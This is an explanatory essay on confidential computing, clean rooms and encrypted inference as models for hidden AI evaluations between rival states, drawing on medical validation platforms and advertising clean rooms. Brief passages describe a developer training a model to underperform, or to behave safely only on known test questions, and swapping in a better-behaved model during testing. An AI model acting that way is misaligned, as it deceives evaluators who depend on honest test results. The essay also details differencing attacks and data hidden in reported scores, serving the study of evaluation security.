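# Confidential data clean rooms and enclave-based algorithm validation as precedents for AI evaluation between states

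## Testing a secret algorithm on secret data

A data clean room is a computing service that analyses several parties' data together under rules on what anyone may run and what may leave. Advertisers use clean rooms to compare customer lists that they may not show each other. Hospitals, statistics offices, banks and merging companies have similar arrangements for analysing information that one side has to keep from another. Sometimes the program is secret too. A company might measure the accuracy of its proprietary diagnostic algorithm on a hospital's scans without taking away any scans or leaving the hospital a copy of the algorithm.

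In the simplest form of the problem, two parties want to know how a model scores on a set of data or test questions. The algorithm owner will not hand over the model, and the data holder will not hand over the data or questions.

### Sending the data, or sending the model

The data holder can send the data. Sending patient records is obviously harmful and usually illegal. Sending test questions does slower harm, because a test is only useful while the model has not seen it, and questions that reach a developer's servers can accidentally end up in the next round of training. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites strong evidence of such leakage in roughly half of 31 language models. Testing a commercial model through its API, the connection by which outsiders send it prompts, also sends the data, because the prompts arrive on the developer's machines in plain text.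 The developer may promise not to keep them, but the evaluator cannot check.

The algorithm owner can instead send the model. Anyone who copies its weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model. It may have cost tens of millions of dollars or more to make, and a thief could use it to cause harm. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received the weights of a leading proprietary model in readable form to protect a benchmark.

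Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that external testing of AI systems must protect both the developer's secrets and the evaluator's, and that proposals have mostly protected the developer's. Let Pₘ be what the model owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and Rₑ what the evaluator needs from the owner to do the evaluation. If these sets overlap, there is a privacy problem. Similarly, let Pₑ be what the evaluator wants to keep from the owner, and Rₘ what the owner needs from the evaluator. The problem is mutual when Pₘ ∩ Rₑ and Pₑ ∩ Rₘ are both non-empty.

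The owner wants to keep private the model's weights, architecture, training methods and data, details of its safeguards, and sometimes even which version is being tested. Evaluators want much of this information. They need to know the version, since otherwise an owner could submit one model and sell another, and they often want a copy without safety training to measure the model's full capabilities. They also want to hide their questions, methods and scoring from the owner. The owner needs assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed bounds and protecting whatever it sees, but it does not strictly need the questions. The easy way to get that assurance is to watch the evaluation, which exposes the questions. A technical method might provide the assurance without the owner having to watch.

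Some evaluators already limit how much they expose their test questions. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, use a "semi-private" set of questions to test commercial models through APIs and hold back the fully private set. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, add that an auditing firm could have a commercial reason for secrecy, since it could treat its prompts as intellectual property and base its business on them.

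Bucknall and colleagues also make a comparison with Volkswagen, whose cars had software that recognised the US federal emissions test from steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The emission controls underperformed outside the test. They suggest that Volkswagen could hardly have written that software without knowing the test in such detail. This is conjecture, and they concede that there are good reasons to publish an emissions test. Still, an AI developer is better placed to cheat than a car maker, because the model normally stays on the developer's machines and the developer usually knows when a test is under way.

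There are two serious objections to keeping tests secret. The first is that a secret test may be a bad one, since nobody can criticise a test they cannot read. Bucknall and colleagues would answer this by accrediting evaluators, or by matching the degree of secrecy to the sensitivity of the subject. Accreditation helps only where both sides trust the same accrediting body. The second objection is that secrecy wastes the model owner's expertise. After an early audit of one of its models, the AI company Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more had it known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept some loss of this kind in exchange for independence. That loss may well be too great when a company and its auditor get on, but it is hard to see an alternative between rivals.

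### Enclaves, attestation and the trusted computing base

A neutral third party could look at everything and report only the score. Bucknall and colleagues expect this to be politically difficult because the owner has to give up some control and both sides have to trust the third party to be honest. An enclave is an attempt to replace the third party with a machine.

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated, memory-encrypted part of a computer, designed so that the machine's operator cannot read what runs inside. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI explains in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the processor fetches data from memory, decrypts it with a key specific to that workload, computes on it in isolation and encrypts the result before writing it back. If the hospital rents a cloud server for its test, an employee of the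 cloud company who copies the server's memory gets scrambled bytes instead of scans. The processor needs the program it starts with in readable form, so the algorithm's owner cannot keep that program secret. The owner can instead start with a small, open program that then fetches the secret part in encrypted form.

Hiding the work from the operator is of little use unless outsiders can tell what software the enclave is running. Attestation gives them a signed statement identifying exactly that software, backed by a key held in the chip. As the software loads, the system computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the code changes. The chip signs the fingerprint, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone confirm the signature came from a genuine chip. Suppose the hospital's engineers have read the test program and computed its fingerprint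 themselves. If someone then adds a line that copies the scans to an outside address, the chip's fingerprint no longer matches theirs, and the hospital does not send the scans.

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the secrecy promise to hold. ANSSI divides it into the manufacturer's part, meaning the processor with its encryption engine and built-in firmware, and the user's part, meaning the software inside the enclave. In the hospital's case, the base includes the chip and the operating system within the enclave but not the cloud company's own operating system, which is why the enclave is attractive. A fault in any layer of the base can defeat the protection the other layers provide. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that still accepts remote logins, where an administrator could sign in after the attestation and change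 the code. Even with a correct attestation, ANSSI does not consider enclaves secure against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted attacks.

### The two millionaires

Andrew Yao's *Protocols for Secure Computations* (1982) opens with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without learning anything else about each other's wealth. Yao put the general problem as follows. Several people each hold a private value, x₁, x₂ and so on, and want to know f(x₁, x₂, …) for some function f that they have agreed on. For the millionaires, f is 1 if x₁ < x₂ and 0 otherwise. Yao solved this with mathematics alone, in an exchange of messages that needs no trusted machine. Trask and colleagues retell it with an enclave, which is easier to follow:

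1. The millionaires agree on a short, open program that takes two bank balances, announces who has more, deletes both figures and shuts down.
2. One of them starts an enclave with that program in it.
3. Each asks for the attestation and checks the fingerprint against the program they agreed on.
4. Each sends a balance into the enclave through an encrypted connection.
5. The enclave releases the answer.

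If one millionaire has 3 million and the other 8 million, both learn that the second is richer. The richer one can also infer from that answer that the other has less than 8 million, and no method can hide this. Yao also recognized that no protocol can stop a participant from behaving as if he had a different number. The poorer millionaire can enter 9 million, and an enclave that works correctly will still report that he is richer. In a model test, a participant could cheat in the same way by loading a weaker or better-behaved model than the one in actual use.

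In a real evaluation, each side may have to consent to running code it cannot fully read, unlike in the millionaires' problem, where both parties can read the whole program. The algorithm owner's code for running the model and the data holder's code for scoring it may both contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues had to deal with this before they could test a proprietary Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on closed questions in 2026.

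### Doing without the trusted chip

Enclaves are one of several privacy-enhancing technologies, which allow computation on data while limiting who can see the data. Some of the others need no special hardware and, in theory, suit the problem better.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting them. For example, a firm could send encrypted salaries to a payroll bureau, which adds them up without seeing them and returns an encrypted total that only the firm can decrypt. In a model test, the data holder encrypts the questions, the algorithm owner runs the model on them without being able to read them, and the data holder decrypts the answers. The model's weights stay with the algorithm owner throughout. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, did this with GPT-2 small, a small language model from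 2019. On one NVIDIA H100, a data-centre chip, their system needed 4,630 seconds to process the prompt and then 544 seconds for each token, or word-piece, of the reply. At that rate, a reply of a hundred tokens takes more than sixteen hours. Their design also assumes that the server follows the procedure, even if it tries to read the data, so the encryption would not reveal whether the algorithm owner had secretly run a different model.

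Secure multi-party computation, which goes back to Yao, splits each secret into pieces that mean nothing alone. *Privacy-enhancing technologies* (2023), from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives an example with three organisations that want to know their average spending. A spends £10,000, which it splits into random pieces of £5,000, £2,000 and £3,000. It keeps the first and sends one each to B and C. B does the same with £15,000 and C with £20,000. Each then adds up the three pieces it holds, which gives £14,000, £13,000 and £18,000. These come to £45,000, so the average is £15,000, and nobody has seen anyone else's figure. Real protocols add steps to stop the pieces from leaking. The ICO warns that the method does not protect the output, and that participants still have to guard against false inputs.

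Federated learning trains one model on several parties' data without pooling the data. For example, three hospitals could build a tumour detector by having a central server send each of them a copy of the model. Each hospital trains its copy on its own scans and sends back only the changes to the model. These changes can still leak information about the scans, so practitioners often combine federated learning with other methods, such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide any single record. Federated learning is a poor fit for a secret algorithm because every data holder receives a copy of the model.

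Speed is the main remaining constraint on cryptographic methods. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 systems that run language models and related models under homomorphic encryption, multi-party computation or a mixture of the two. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, while models in commercial use exceed a trillion. The paper projects minutes to hours of computing per token for a 70-billion-parameter model. Speeds are improving, and *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processed an encrypted 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, in 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. But those times exclude generating the answer, and a test may have thousands of questions.

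Enclaves slow computation far less than fully homomorphic encryption, which the ICO in 2023 put at several thousand times slower than ordinary computing. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports a 4–8% loss of throughput on H100 chips. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found losses of 1–3% on the newer B200 with careful configuration and 30–40% without it. Both work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, so they have an interest in reporting low figures. For a large model, an enclave is the realistic choice at present, but it requires trusting the chip's manufacturer.

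### Five questions, and two states

An enclave can show which program ran. Whether that program was a fair test is for people to judge, and so is what to do about a participant who lied about the input. Any arrangement for computing on secret information, from whatever trade, has to answer five questions:

1. Who may take part? Some data holders admit anyone who signs a contract, others only people they have vetted.
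2. Who approves the code? Code approval is the step in which a party reviews and permits a program before it may run on that party's asset.
3. Where does it run? It might be the data holder's own building, the algorithm owner's servers or an enclave at a cloud company, and each choice gives somebody physical control.
4. What may leave? An average over a thousand test questions says little about any one of them, but two averages that differ by a single question give away the result on that question.
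5. What happens to a party that cheats? Companies rely on a legal backstop, the contract terms, liability and penalties that apply if the technical controls fail or someone abuses them.

The hardest setting for all five is a test between governments. Suppose state A holds an advanced AI model and state B holds secret tests of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid. The two are rivals but want a result both will accept. A fears that B will copy the weights or work out how the model was made, while B fears that A will learn the questions, which would also reveal what B knows about weapons and power grids. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer who had the questions could train the model to underperform on those tasks, or to behave safely only on them. It proposes hardware that would guarantee to both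 sides that only the final result gets out.

Such a guarantee depends on the hardware's maker being trustworthy. Trask and colleagues say that today's enclaves protect users who believe the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer will not collude against them. A hospital can reasonably believe that, but state B may find that both companies answer to the government of state A or to one of its allies. ANSSI also notes that enclave security does not account for state-level attackers in the supply chain. A hospital whose scans turn up on a competitor's server can sue. If A reads B's test questions, B has no higher court to turn to and has to write new ones.

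## Validating medical algorithms on patient records

An algorithm that reads X-rays well in one hospital may do badly in another where the patients are older or the scanners come from a different manufacturer. Developers therefore need to test their products on records from many hospitals, and the US Food and Drug Administration expects evidence that a model works across different patients and equipment. Privacy law and fear of theft make hospitals slow to share records. Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues add that a hospital may carry more of the risk than the developer and receive less of the profit (*Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, 2023). Developers are also reluctant to share, because they do not want to leave copies of a valuable algorithm in every hospital that tests it.

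From the start, EscrowAI, a commercial product, hid the algorithm from the hospital. MedPerf, a free platform, initially gave the hospital a copy and began using enclaves only in 2026.

### From a university project to a product

In October 2020 the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), which treats patients and develops medical algorithms, joined Intel, Microsoft and the security company Fortanix to build a system for testing algorithms in enclaves. Fortanix (2020) announced that the partners would begin with simulated patients and an algorithm that identifies injured people who need a blood transfusion. The algorithm had already been shown to work in practice, so they could compare its results in the enclave with a known standard. They also planned to check whether an intruder could access the model or the data at any point. Grant money from Intel funded the proof of concept.

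In June 2021, according to Microsoft, the system sent algorithms to two data holders and ran them on real patient records. The team then formed a company, BeeKeeperAI, led by Michael Blum, a cardiologist who had directed UCSF's digital health centre. The company announced in April 2022 that it had licensed the technology from the university, and Blum announced the commercial release of its platform, EscrowAI, in May 2023.

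### A run on EscrowAI

Suppose a company wants to test a heart-failure model on a hospital's records. The steps below come mainly from a corporate e-book, *Realizing the full potential of healthcare AI*, and from Microsoft's *BeeKeeperAI delivers the secure future of AI development with Azure Confidential Ledger* (2023).

1. The company and the hospital agree on a Project Opportunity Statement. It describes the model, the data the model needs, what the output must contain and any conflicts of interest.
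2. The hospital picks out and prepares records to the company's specification, and attests that they meet it.
3. The hospital encrypts the records on its own machines and stores them in its own account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud.
4. Once it has the hospital's attestation, the company encrypts its model and uploads it to EscrowAI, which packages it to run in an enclave.
5. The company requests a run and the hospital accepts. EscrowAI creates the enclave inside the hospital's Azure account.
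6. The enclave fetches the records through a link that works for no other machine. It decrypts the records and the model, and the model runs.
7. EscrowAI checks the resulting report and sends it to the company.
8. EscrowAI shuts down the enclave, destroying the copies inside, and a ledger that nobody can later alter keeps a record of which version of the model ran on which version of the data.

The hospital approves the project and accepts the run, but it never reads the code. The enclave protects the hospital by preventing the program from sending out anything except the report.

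The enclave's location gives the hospital some further control, because the records stay in the hospital's own account and it can turn down any run. The hospital's administrators still cannot read the model inside the enclave. Both sides have to rely on Microsoft, and BeeKeeperAI's *EscrowAI v1.5.1 System Capabilities* (2024) also lists a third party that manages the encryption keys.

The ledger can show that the final version of an algorithm had not been run on the test records in EscrowAI before, but not that the developer never obtained those records somewhere else. Alan Czeszynski, the company's head of product, overstated this when he told Microsoft that the ledger makes it possible to prove "with absolute certainty" that a developer had not seen the test data before running its final algorithm.

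### What the report check covers

Only the report leaves the enclave, so the secrecy of the records depends on what the report can contain. According to Microsoft, the algorithm itself produces the report, which gives its performance and some general characteristics of the data. A dishonest developer could therefore hide patient data in it. If the model is right 87% of the time, for example, its code could write the score as 0.8719460523, where the last eight digits are a patient's date of birth, 23 May 1946. Rounding every score to two decimal places would remove those digits, but the code could still leak a little information by deliberately getting certain cases wrong. A developer allowed to run the model repeatedly could leak a little more each time.

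BeeKeeperAI's feature list includes standardised reports and "report content checking and enforcement policies", without further detail. Mary Beth Chalk, a co-founder, said in an interview for TechTarget's *Fostering health AI development with confidential computing* that the platform also looks for malicious activity and data theft inside the enclave. Neither description states the rules, so a hospital could not tell from them whether a person or a program checks the reports, or how few patients a published figure may describe.

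It is also unclear who approves the report. According to BeeKeeperAI's *Rethinking Data Access* (2022), a brochure for hospitals and developers, the health system does. According to a revised version, *Leveraging Privacy Enhancing Technology to Accelerate Secure Data Collaborations* (2024), the health system and the developer both do, but only the developer receives the performance report unless the two have agreed otherwise. Since a hospital can hardly approve a report it does not receive, approval may mean only agreeing on its format in the Project Opportunity Statement.

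This default suits a company gathering evidence for a regulator, but it would not suit state B, which wants to know how state A's model performed. The default also makes a bad result easy to hide, although the rules of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a membership body that certifies EscrowAI, forbid withholding adverse data.

BeeKeeperAI has described more elaborate checks in two patent applications. Both concern models that train on the records inside the enclave, so the developer receives new weights as well as a score. Releasing weights is riskier than releasing a score because a model can memorise parts of its training data. In *Systems and Methods for Measuring Data Exfiltration Vulnerability and Dynamic Differential Privacy*, Czeszynski, Chalk and Rogers propose to measure this risk by attacking the model before it leaves the enclave.

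The inventors are concerned with model inversion, in which an outsider feeds the finished model a very large number of inputs and uses the outputs to train a second model that predicts whether a given patient was in the training data. The platform can build a more accurate version of this attack than any outsider because it has the real training records. If its own attack mostly fails, the records are fairly safe. If the attack succeeds, the platform can add more noise through differential privacy. The inventors treat the accuracy of their attack as the upper limit on what an outsider could achieve, which is true only if no outsider has a better method.

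In the other application, the system first checks whether the algorithm comes from a trusted source, which may depend on the developer's reputation. The patent examiner's decision, reproduced in Prosecution Insights' *Systems and Methods for Data Exfiltration Prevention in a Zero-Trust Environment*, describes the procedure. If the source is trusted, the system looks for accidental leaks, for example by comparing the weights with the data; otherwise it looks for deliberate theft, such as copied or planted data. It blocks the export of the weights if it finds either. The examiner rejected the claims as an abstract idea in January 2026, in a non-final decision that has no bearing on whether the method works. Rival states would skip the first check because neither would trust the other.

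Both applications show that the company has thought about theft by a hostile developer. But an application is not evidence that the product uses the method, so neither can be taken as a description of the check on a validation report.

### Early results and the time saved

Intel's *Privacy Preserving Data Collaboration Methods that Accelerate Healthcare Innovation* names three models that BeeKeeperAI had worked on validating by July 2021, but gives no results. One measured haemodynamic stability (how steady a patient's blood pressure and circulation are), another detected COVID-19, and the third sorted patients with diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, by the treatment they needed. Together they used health records, lung X-rays and photographs of the back of the eye. No title in Blum's index of BeeKeeperAI's press releases and posts refers to results from any of the three. Intel's account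 is evidence that enclaves can handle quite different sorts of medical data. Readers would need the accuracy figures and some comparison with an ordinary test to judge whether the hidden tests were any good.

In October 2022, BeeKeeperAI reported in more detail on a later project, in which scientists at the drug company Novartis ran an algorithm for a rare childhood disease on UCSF records of 28 children with the disease and 2,000 matched controls. The scientists read the performance report, adjusted the algorithm and ran it again on the same records. BeeKeeperAI said this "significantly improved" the algorithm's predictions but gave no figures. It also called the project the first use of confidential computing to run an algorithm on protected health information without anyone seeing it, a claim that is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's June 2021 account.

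Running the algorithm again is reasonable when the aim is to improve it, but it spoils the records as a test. The developer learns something about the hidden patients from each report, and after several rounds the algorithm may fit those 28 children better than it fits anyone else. With so few children, correctly identifying one more raises the detection rate by 3.6 percentage points. BeeKeeperAI said that the algorithm was ready for further validation at other hospitals, which would be the real test. An AI developer allowed unlimited runs against secret questions could similarly learn from the scores without reading the questions.

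The company's main selling point is speed. Chalk told TechTarget that the founders, while still at UCSF, had seen approvals take nine, 12 or 18 months for what was essentially two months of computing. The company promised to cut contracting and approval time by 50–60% in its 2022 brochure, 60–70% in the revised version and "up to 90%" in its e-book, which puts the usual wait at 12 to 18 months. An 18-month wait would fall to nine months with a 50% saving and to less than two with a 90% saving. Chalk also said in Intel's paper that enclaves halve the time it takes to validate an algorithm. These figures are all the vendor's own estimates, and it published no timings of actual projects with them.

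Two outside papers give some support to the claim that approvals are slow. Karargyris and colleagues write that agreements to share hospital data often take several months or more, and Soin, Bhatu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing*, write of several weeks, if not months. Neither group measured the delay, and each was presenting its own alternative to data sharing. Neither paper supports the 90% figure. Enclaves plausibly shorten negotiations by some unknown amount, because there is less to negotiate when nobody receives the data, but a hospital's lawyers and ethics board still have to decide whether they believe that nobody will receive it.

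### MedPerf: sending the model to the hospital

MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of companies and universities that produces AI benchmarks, designed MedPerf to compare many models across many hospitals. In this method, which MLCommons calls federated evaluation, each hospital receives the models, runs them on its own records, and sends back only the scores. Scores contain far less information than the model changes that hospitals send back in federated learning, so less can leak.

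Each test, or benchmark, has a committee, which may include regulators, doctors and patients' representatives. The committee defines the medical task and supplies two programs, one that puts every hospital's data into the same form and one that computes the scores. Developers submit models, and the committee approves those that pass a compatibility test. Each hospital then downloads the models, reviews them for safety and runs them. It looks at the scores and decides whether to upload them. *MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2021), an early description of the design, required that new code have no network access and only limited access to the hospital's files. MedPerf's central server never holds the models or the records, only fingerprints of them, which participants can use to check that nobody has changed a file.

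MedPerf works on a fairly large scale. In a competition to outline brain tumours on scans, it ran 41 models at 32 sites on six continents. MLCommons later used it to test a tumour model on 1,568 brain scans at seven sites in North America and Europe. The model had trained on 10,208 scans from 53 sites.

MedPerf gave the hospital more control than EscrowAI does. Hospital staff could examine the model's package before running it, and they saw the scores before anyone else. But the developer could not keep the model secret from the hospital, which held a working copy. Karargyris and colleagues left the protection of models to later versions of MedPerf and to developers, and proposed standard terms that would forbid hospitals to reverse-engineer a model. They also described testing private models through an API, but then the model's owner or the owner's cloud provider handles the patients' data.

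Running every test by hand was also slow. In a proof of concept with Intel and Notre Dame, MLCommons let the data owner place its records in an enclave together with a policy on their use. Software in the enclave applied the policy to each request, and the records never left the enclave.

In August 2026 MedPerf moved into enclaves on Google's cloud. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, the models run on machines with NVIDIA H100 chips, and the hospitals, the developers and Google cannot see one another's data or code during a test. The system releases patient data only after attestation succeeds. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview* describes the service as one for parties that distrust each other. The cloud project's operator has full administrative rights over the project but cannot read the data or change the code.

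This gives developers the secrecy they lacked but limits what the hospital can inspect. An enclave can confirm that it is running the approved code, but a hospital that can no longer see the model must either let others approve it or approve only its cryptographic fingerprint. Mitchell does not explain who now approves the code. The benchmark committee is the obvious candidate, though its members would have to see the code or trust the developer's account of it.

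Researchers are already using the new system on brain scans from several countries. Mitchell reports that one model reached 95% accuracy at one institution and 63% at another. A developer who had tested it only at the first would have greatly overestimated how good it was. The gap may come from differences in patients, scanners or tumour labelling, and the two percentages alone are not enough to separate these causes.

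### Replacing the enclave with cryptography

The developer and the hospital can avoid trusting a chip, but this takes far more computing. Soin and colleagues tested this approach with CrypTFlow2, an open-source tool that turns an ordinary model into a secure two-party computation. The tool makes two programs. The developer's program reads the model's weights, and the hospital's program reads an X-ray. They compute a diagnosis by exchanging values that look random to each side. The hospital learns the diagnosis but not the weights, and the developer learns nothing about the patient. The tool builds both programs from the model's architecture, so the method does not hide the architecture, which some developers also want to protect.

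The group ran a chest X-ray model with 7 million parameters on 1,149 images from seven sites in the United States and India, with and without encryption. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The average AUROC was 0.89 on one set of images and 0.90 on the other, both with and without encryption. The largest change for any single diagnosis was 0.02.

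Encryption made the test about 3,000 times slower, raising the time per image from about 0.3 seconds to 15 minutes. Each X-ray was a 0.3-megabyte file, but the two machines exchanged 60 gigabytes to process it. At that rate, processing the full set one image at a time would take 12 days and generate about 69 terabytes of traffic. Using more machines in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the traffic.

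Soin and colleagues argue that 15 minutes is negligible compared with the weeks or months that legal agreements take. This is fair for a small model and a modest number of images, provided that encryption would lead hospitals to sign faster, which the group did not test. They also left a comparison of costs to later work. Their model was tiny by current standards, since even Llama-3-8B, a small language model, has over a thousand times as many parameters.

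### Who vouches for the hidden data

Neither an enclave nor an encrypted protocol can verify that the hospital's records are what the hospital says they are. The hospital may have mislabelled some scans or left out the difficult cases. If it owned a share in a competing product, it might even want the model to fail. In an ordinary test the developer could look through the data and complain, but in a hidden test the developer cannot see the data.

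In EscrowAI, the developer writes a specification for the data and, according to CHAI's *BeeKeeperAI*, the hospital is responsible for attesting that its records meet it. This attestation comes from the hospital's staff, unlike an enclave's, which comes from a key in a chip. The developer gets a summary of the data, which might reveal that half the patients are children when the specification asked for adults. The ledger also records which version of the data the model ran on, so the hospital cannot swap the records afterwards and deny it. Beyond that, the developer depends on the hospital's honesty and on CHAI, which requires both sides to disclose conflicts of interest and can suspend EscrowAI's certification if BeeKeeperAI does not enforce this. The Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, one of the first two institutions to use EscrowAI under CHAI's certification, is an investor in BeeKeeperAI.

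MedPerf moves part of the job from the hospital to the committee. The committee's program prepares the data in the same way at every site, looks for anomalies and corrupted files, and computes statistics that the hospital can agree to share. The committee then decides whether to admit the dataset. In early use, participants told Karargyris and colleagues that the system gave too little information about each dataset, and administrators had to inspect the pairings of models and datasets by hand before approving them. The hospital also labels its own data, and although a program can detect that a scan is missing half its slices, it cannot detect that a malignant tumour was marked as benign.

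When a benchmark includes dozens of hospitals, the committee can compare them. A site where every model does unusually badly deserves a closer look. This helps catch careless errors, but such results are weak evidence of cheating, because honest hospitals can differ as much as the two in Mitchell's example. The comparison is impossible when there is only one data holder.

Soin and colleagues had better reason to trust their labels. They labeled one set of images by the majority view of five radiologists and the other by the consensus of three. A similar panel could check a secret medical test if both the hospital and the developer trusted its members to keep it confidential. For state B's questions on biological weapons, the panel would need experts whom B allowed to read the questions and whom A trusted to say whether the answer key was right. Without such experts, A would have no reason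 to accept a failing score, even if it had verified the chip, the program and the arithmetic.

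## Advertising clean rooms and their output rules

An advertiser may run dozens of queries on the same customer records, whereas a hospital testing an algorithm releases only occasional reports, each of which a person could review. Research data centres employ people to check results, but advertising clean rooms mostly use a program. The program has to check answers in combination, because two answers that are harmless separately can together reveal what one person bought.

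### What the two companies want to know

Suppose a coffee company advertises on a television network's streaming service. The network knows which subscribers saw the advertisement, and the coffee company knows who bought its coffee. To find out whether the advertisement worked, someone has to combine the two lists. The companies would like to know how many subscribers are also customers, how many of those who saw the advertisement then bought the coffee, and whether they would have bought it anyway. The coffee company may also want a list of people to target next, such as subscribers who have stopped buying its coffee.

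Neither company wants to hand over its list. The network makes money from what it knows about its viewers, the coffee company does not want outsiders to see each customer's purchases, and privacy law restricts both. In a clean room, each company typically replaces its customers' e-mail addresses with hashes, and the service matches rows with the same hash. Hashing provides little protection because anyone who already has an address can compute its hash, so most of the protection has to come from the rules on which queries may run and which results may leave the clean room.

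### Google's Ads Data Hub

Ads Data Hub lets advertisers analyse Google's records of who saw and clicked on their advertisements on YouTube and other Google services. Advertisers write queries in SQL, the standard language for searching databases, and can combine Google's records with their own. Google both holds the data and operates the clean room. Google's checks limit what advertisers learn about its users, but not what Google can see.

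According to Google's *Privacy checks in Ads Data Hub*, static checks first examine the text of the query for obvious problems, such as an attempt to export user identifiers. A data access budget then limits how many times an advertiser can use the same piece of data. Ads Data Hub warns advertisers who are close to the limit.

The main output rule in Ads Data Hub is a minimum number of users for each row of the result. The minimum is about 50 users if the advertiser chooses a mode called difference checks, about 20 if it chooses added noise, and about 10 for queries that use only clicks and conversions (purchases or other actions that follow an advertisement). Suppose a query in noise mode counts the people who saw each of three campaigns and finds 314, 2,718 and 18. Ads Data Hub returns the first two rows, with noise added, and drops the third.

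### Two sums and one person's spending

A threshold stops the network from asking what one customer spent, but the network can get the same information by differencing. Suppose it gives the clean room a list of 60 subscribers and asks how much they spent on coffee in total. The answer is $7,200. It then removes one subscriber, Maria, from the list and asks again. The remaining 59 people spent $7,010. Both groups are above a threshold of 50, so the clean room releases both totals, and the network now knows that Maria spent $190.

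Raising the threshold would not help, since the difference between totals for 10,001 and 10,000 people would still reveal Maria's spending. The network also does not need to write a suspicious query that mentions Maria, because it controls one of the two lists and can edit it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which has its own clean room service, warns customers about the same attack. AWS's *How differential privacy helps unlock insights without revealing data at the individual-level* describes an advertiser that removes users from its analysis one by one to find out which of them saw an advertisement.

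Google's difference checks are meant to catch this by comparing each new result with the analyst's earlier ones. In an example from Google's *Difference checks*, one job returns 400 users for a campaign and a second returns 401. Ads Data Hub drops the second figure because the groups differ by one person. It also compares totals. If one job returns campaigns of 400 and 1,367 users and the next returns 402 and 1,367, Ads Data Hub withholds the entire second result. The comparison depends on who is in the groups, so two groups of 400 with nobody in common can both pass.

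An advertiser who looks at the same campaign every morning can lose rows to these checks without doing anything wrong, because every result adds to the history that later results must differ from, and Google's records may change slightly between two runs of a query. Google lets analysts recover part of the loss by merging the dropped rows. For example, groups of 45 and 6 users are too small on their own, but together they make 51 and can appear as one row. Even so, Google admits that the checking method often causes "significant and unpredictable data redaction", and now describes it as a legacy alternative to noise.

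An attacker might also get around the checks by using several queries. The network could ask for the total spending of 120 subscribers, then of 60 of them, and then of everyone in the other 60 except Maria. Subtracting the two smaller totals from the largest again leaves only Maria's spending, although any two of these groups differ by at least 60 people. If the two smaller groups were rows of a single job, their combined 119 users would be suspiciously close to 120. If they were in separate jobs, comparing results two at a time would probably miss the connection. Two companies could also get around the checks by pooling their answers, since Google says it compares results with the analyst's own past results.

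### AWS Clean Rooms

AWS hosts clean rooms for other companies' data and lets the data's owners set most of the rules. Each owner attaches an analysis rule to each table it contributes, and nobody can query a table that has no rule. AWS offers three types of rule. An aggregation rule permits only counts, sums and averages. A list rule permits row-by-row lists of customers who appear in both tables. A custom rule permits whatever queries the owner has approved.

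AWS's *Aggregation analysis rule* gives the example of a manufacturer that wants to know which of its products customers return to a retailer. The retailer lets the manufacturer add up returns and group them by state. Queries can use hashed e-mail addresses to match and count customers, but can never output the addresses. Every query must also match the retailer's table against the manufacturer's, which prevents the manufacturer from exploring the retailer's other customers. Each row of the result must cover at least 100 people and two types of product. Afterwards the retailer checks the query log against what the companies agreed, and has to rely on the contract if the queries don't comply.

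The list rule discloses much more, because it shows that each person on the list is in both companies' records. AWS (2025) suggests the rule for building targeted audiences. An advertiser needs individual customers for that, so a threshold would defeat the purpose.

When a query uses several owners' tables, the strictest rule applies. If one owner requires at least 100 people per row and another requires 150, each row must include at least 150. This is sensible for parties that distrust each other, because neither can weaken the other's protection. AWS removes rows that fall below the threshold, and the output does not indicate that it has done so.

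Owners can still choose weak protection. AWS accepts any threshold from 2 to 100,000 in a custom rule, and a threshold of two is close to useless because an analyst who knows one person's figure can subtract it and get the other's. AWS's *Minimum aggregation thresholds* also warns about calculations inside a sum. An analyst could total all salaries but count the salary of everyone outside one postal code as zero. The row would cover thousands of people, although the total came from a handful. AWS blocks such expressions by default, but an owner can allow them for a partner it trusts.

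Under a custom rule, the analyst stores a query as an analysis template, and every owner whose data it uses must allow it. Snowflake's competing service also requires approval from all the affected parties. AWS promises in *Reviewing a SQL analysis template* that only approved code runs, that it reaches only the specified tables, and that results go only to the agreed recipient. AWS does not vouch for what the code does, and it tells owners to read the code themselves or find an auditor they trust.

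An owner who approves a template does not always know what will run. Since January, AWS (2026) has allowed templates written in PySpark, a tool for larger data-processing programs, to take new values each time they run. An owner might approve a program that totals spending for a chosen group of customers. The analyst could then run it on two groups that differ by one person and so carry out a differencing attack using only approved code. A careful reviewer would have to consider every value the program accepts as well as its text.

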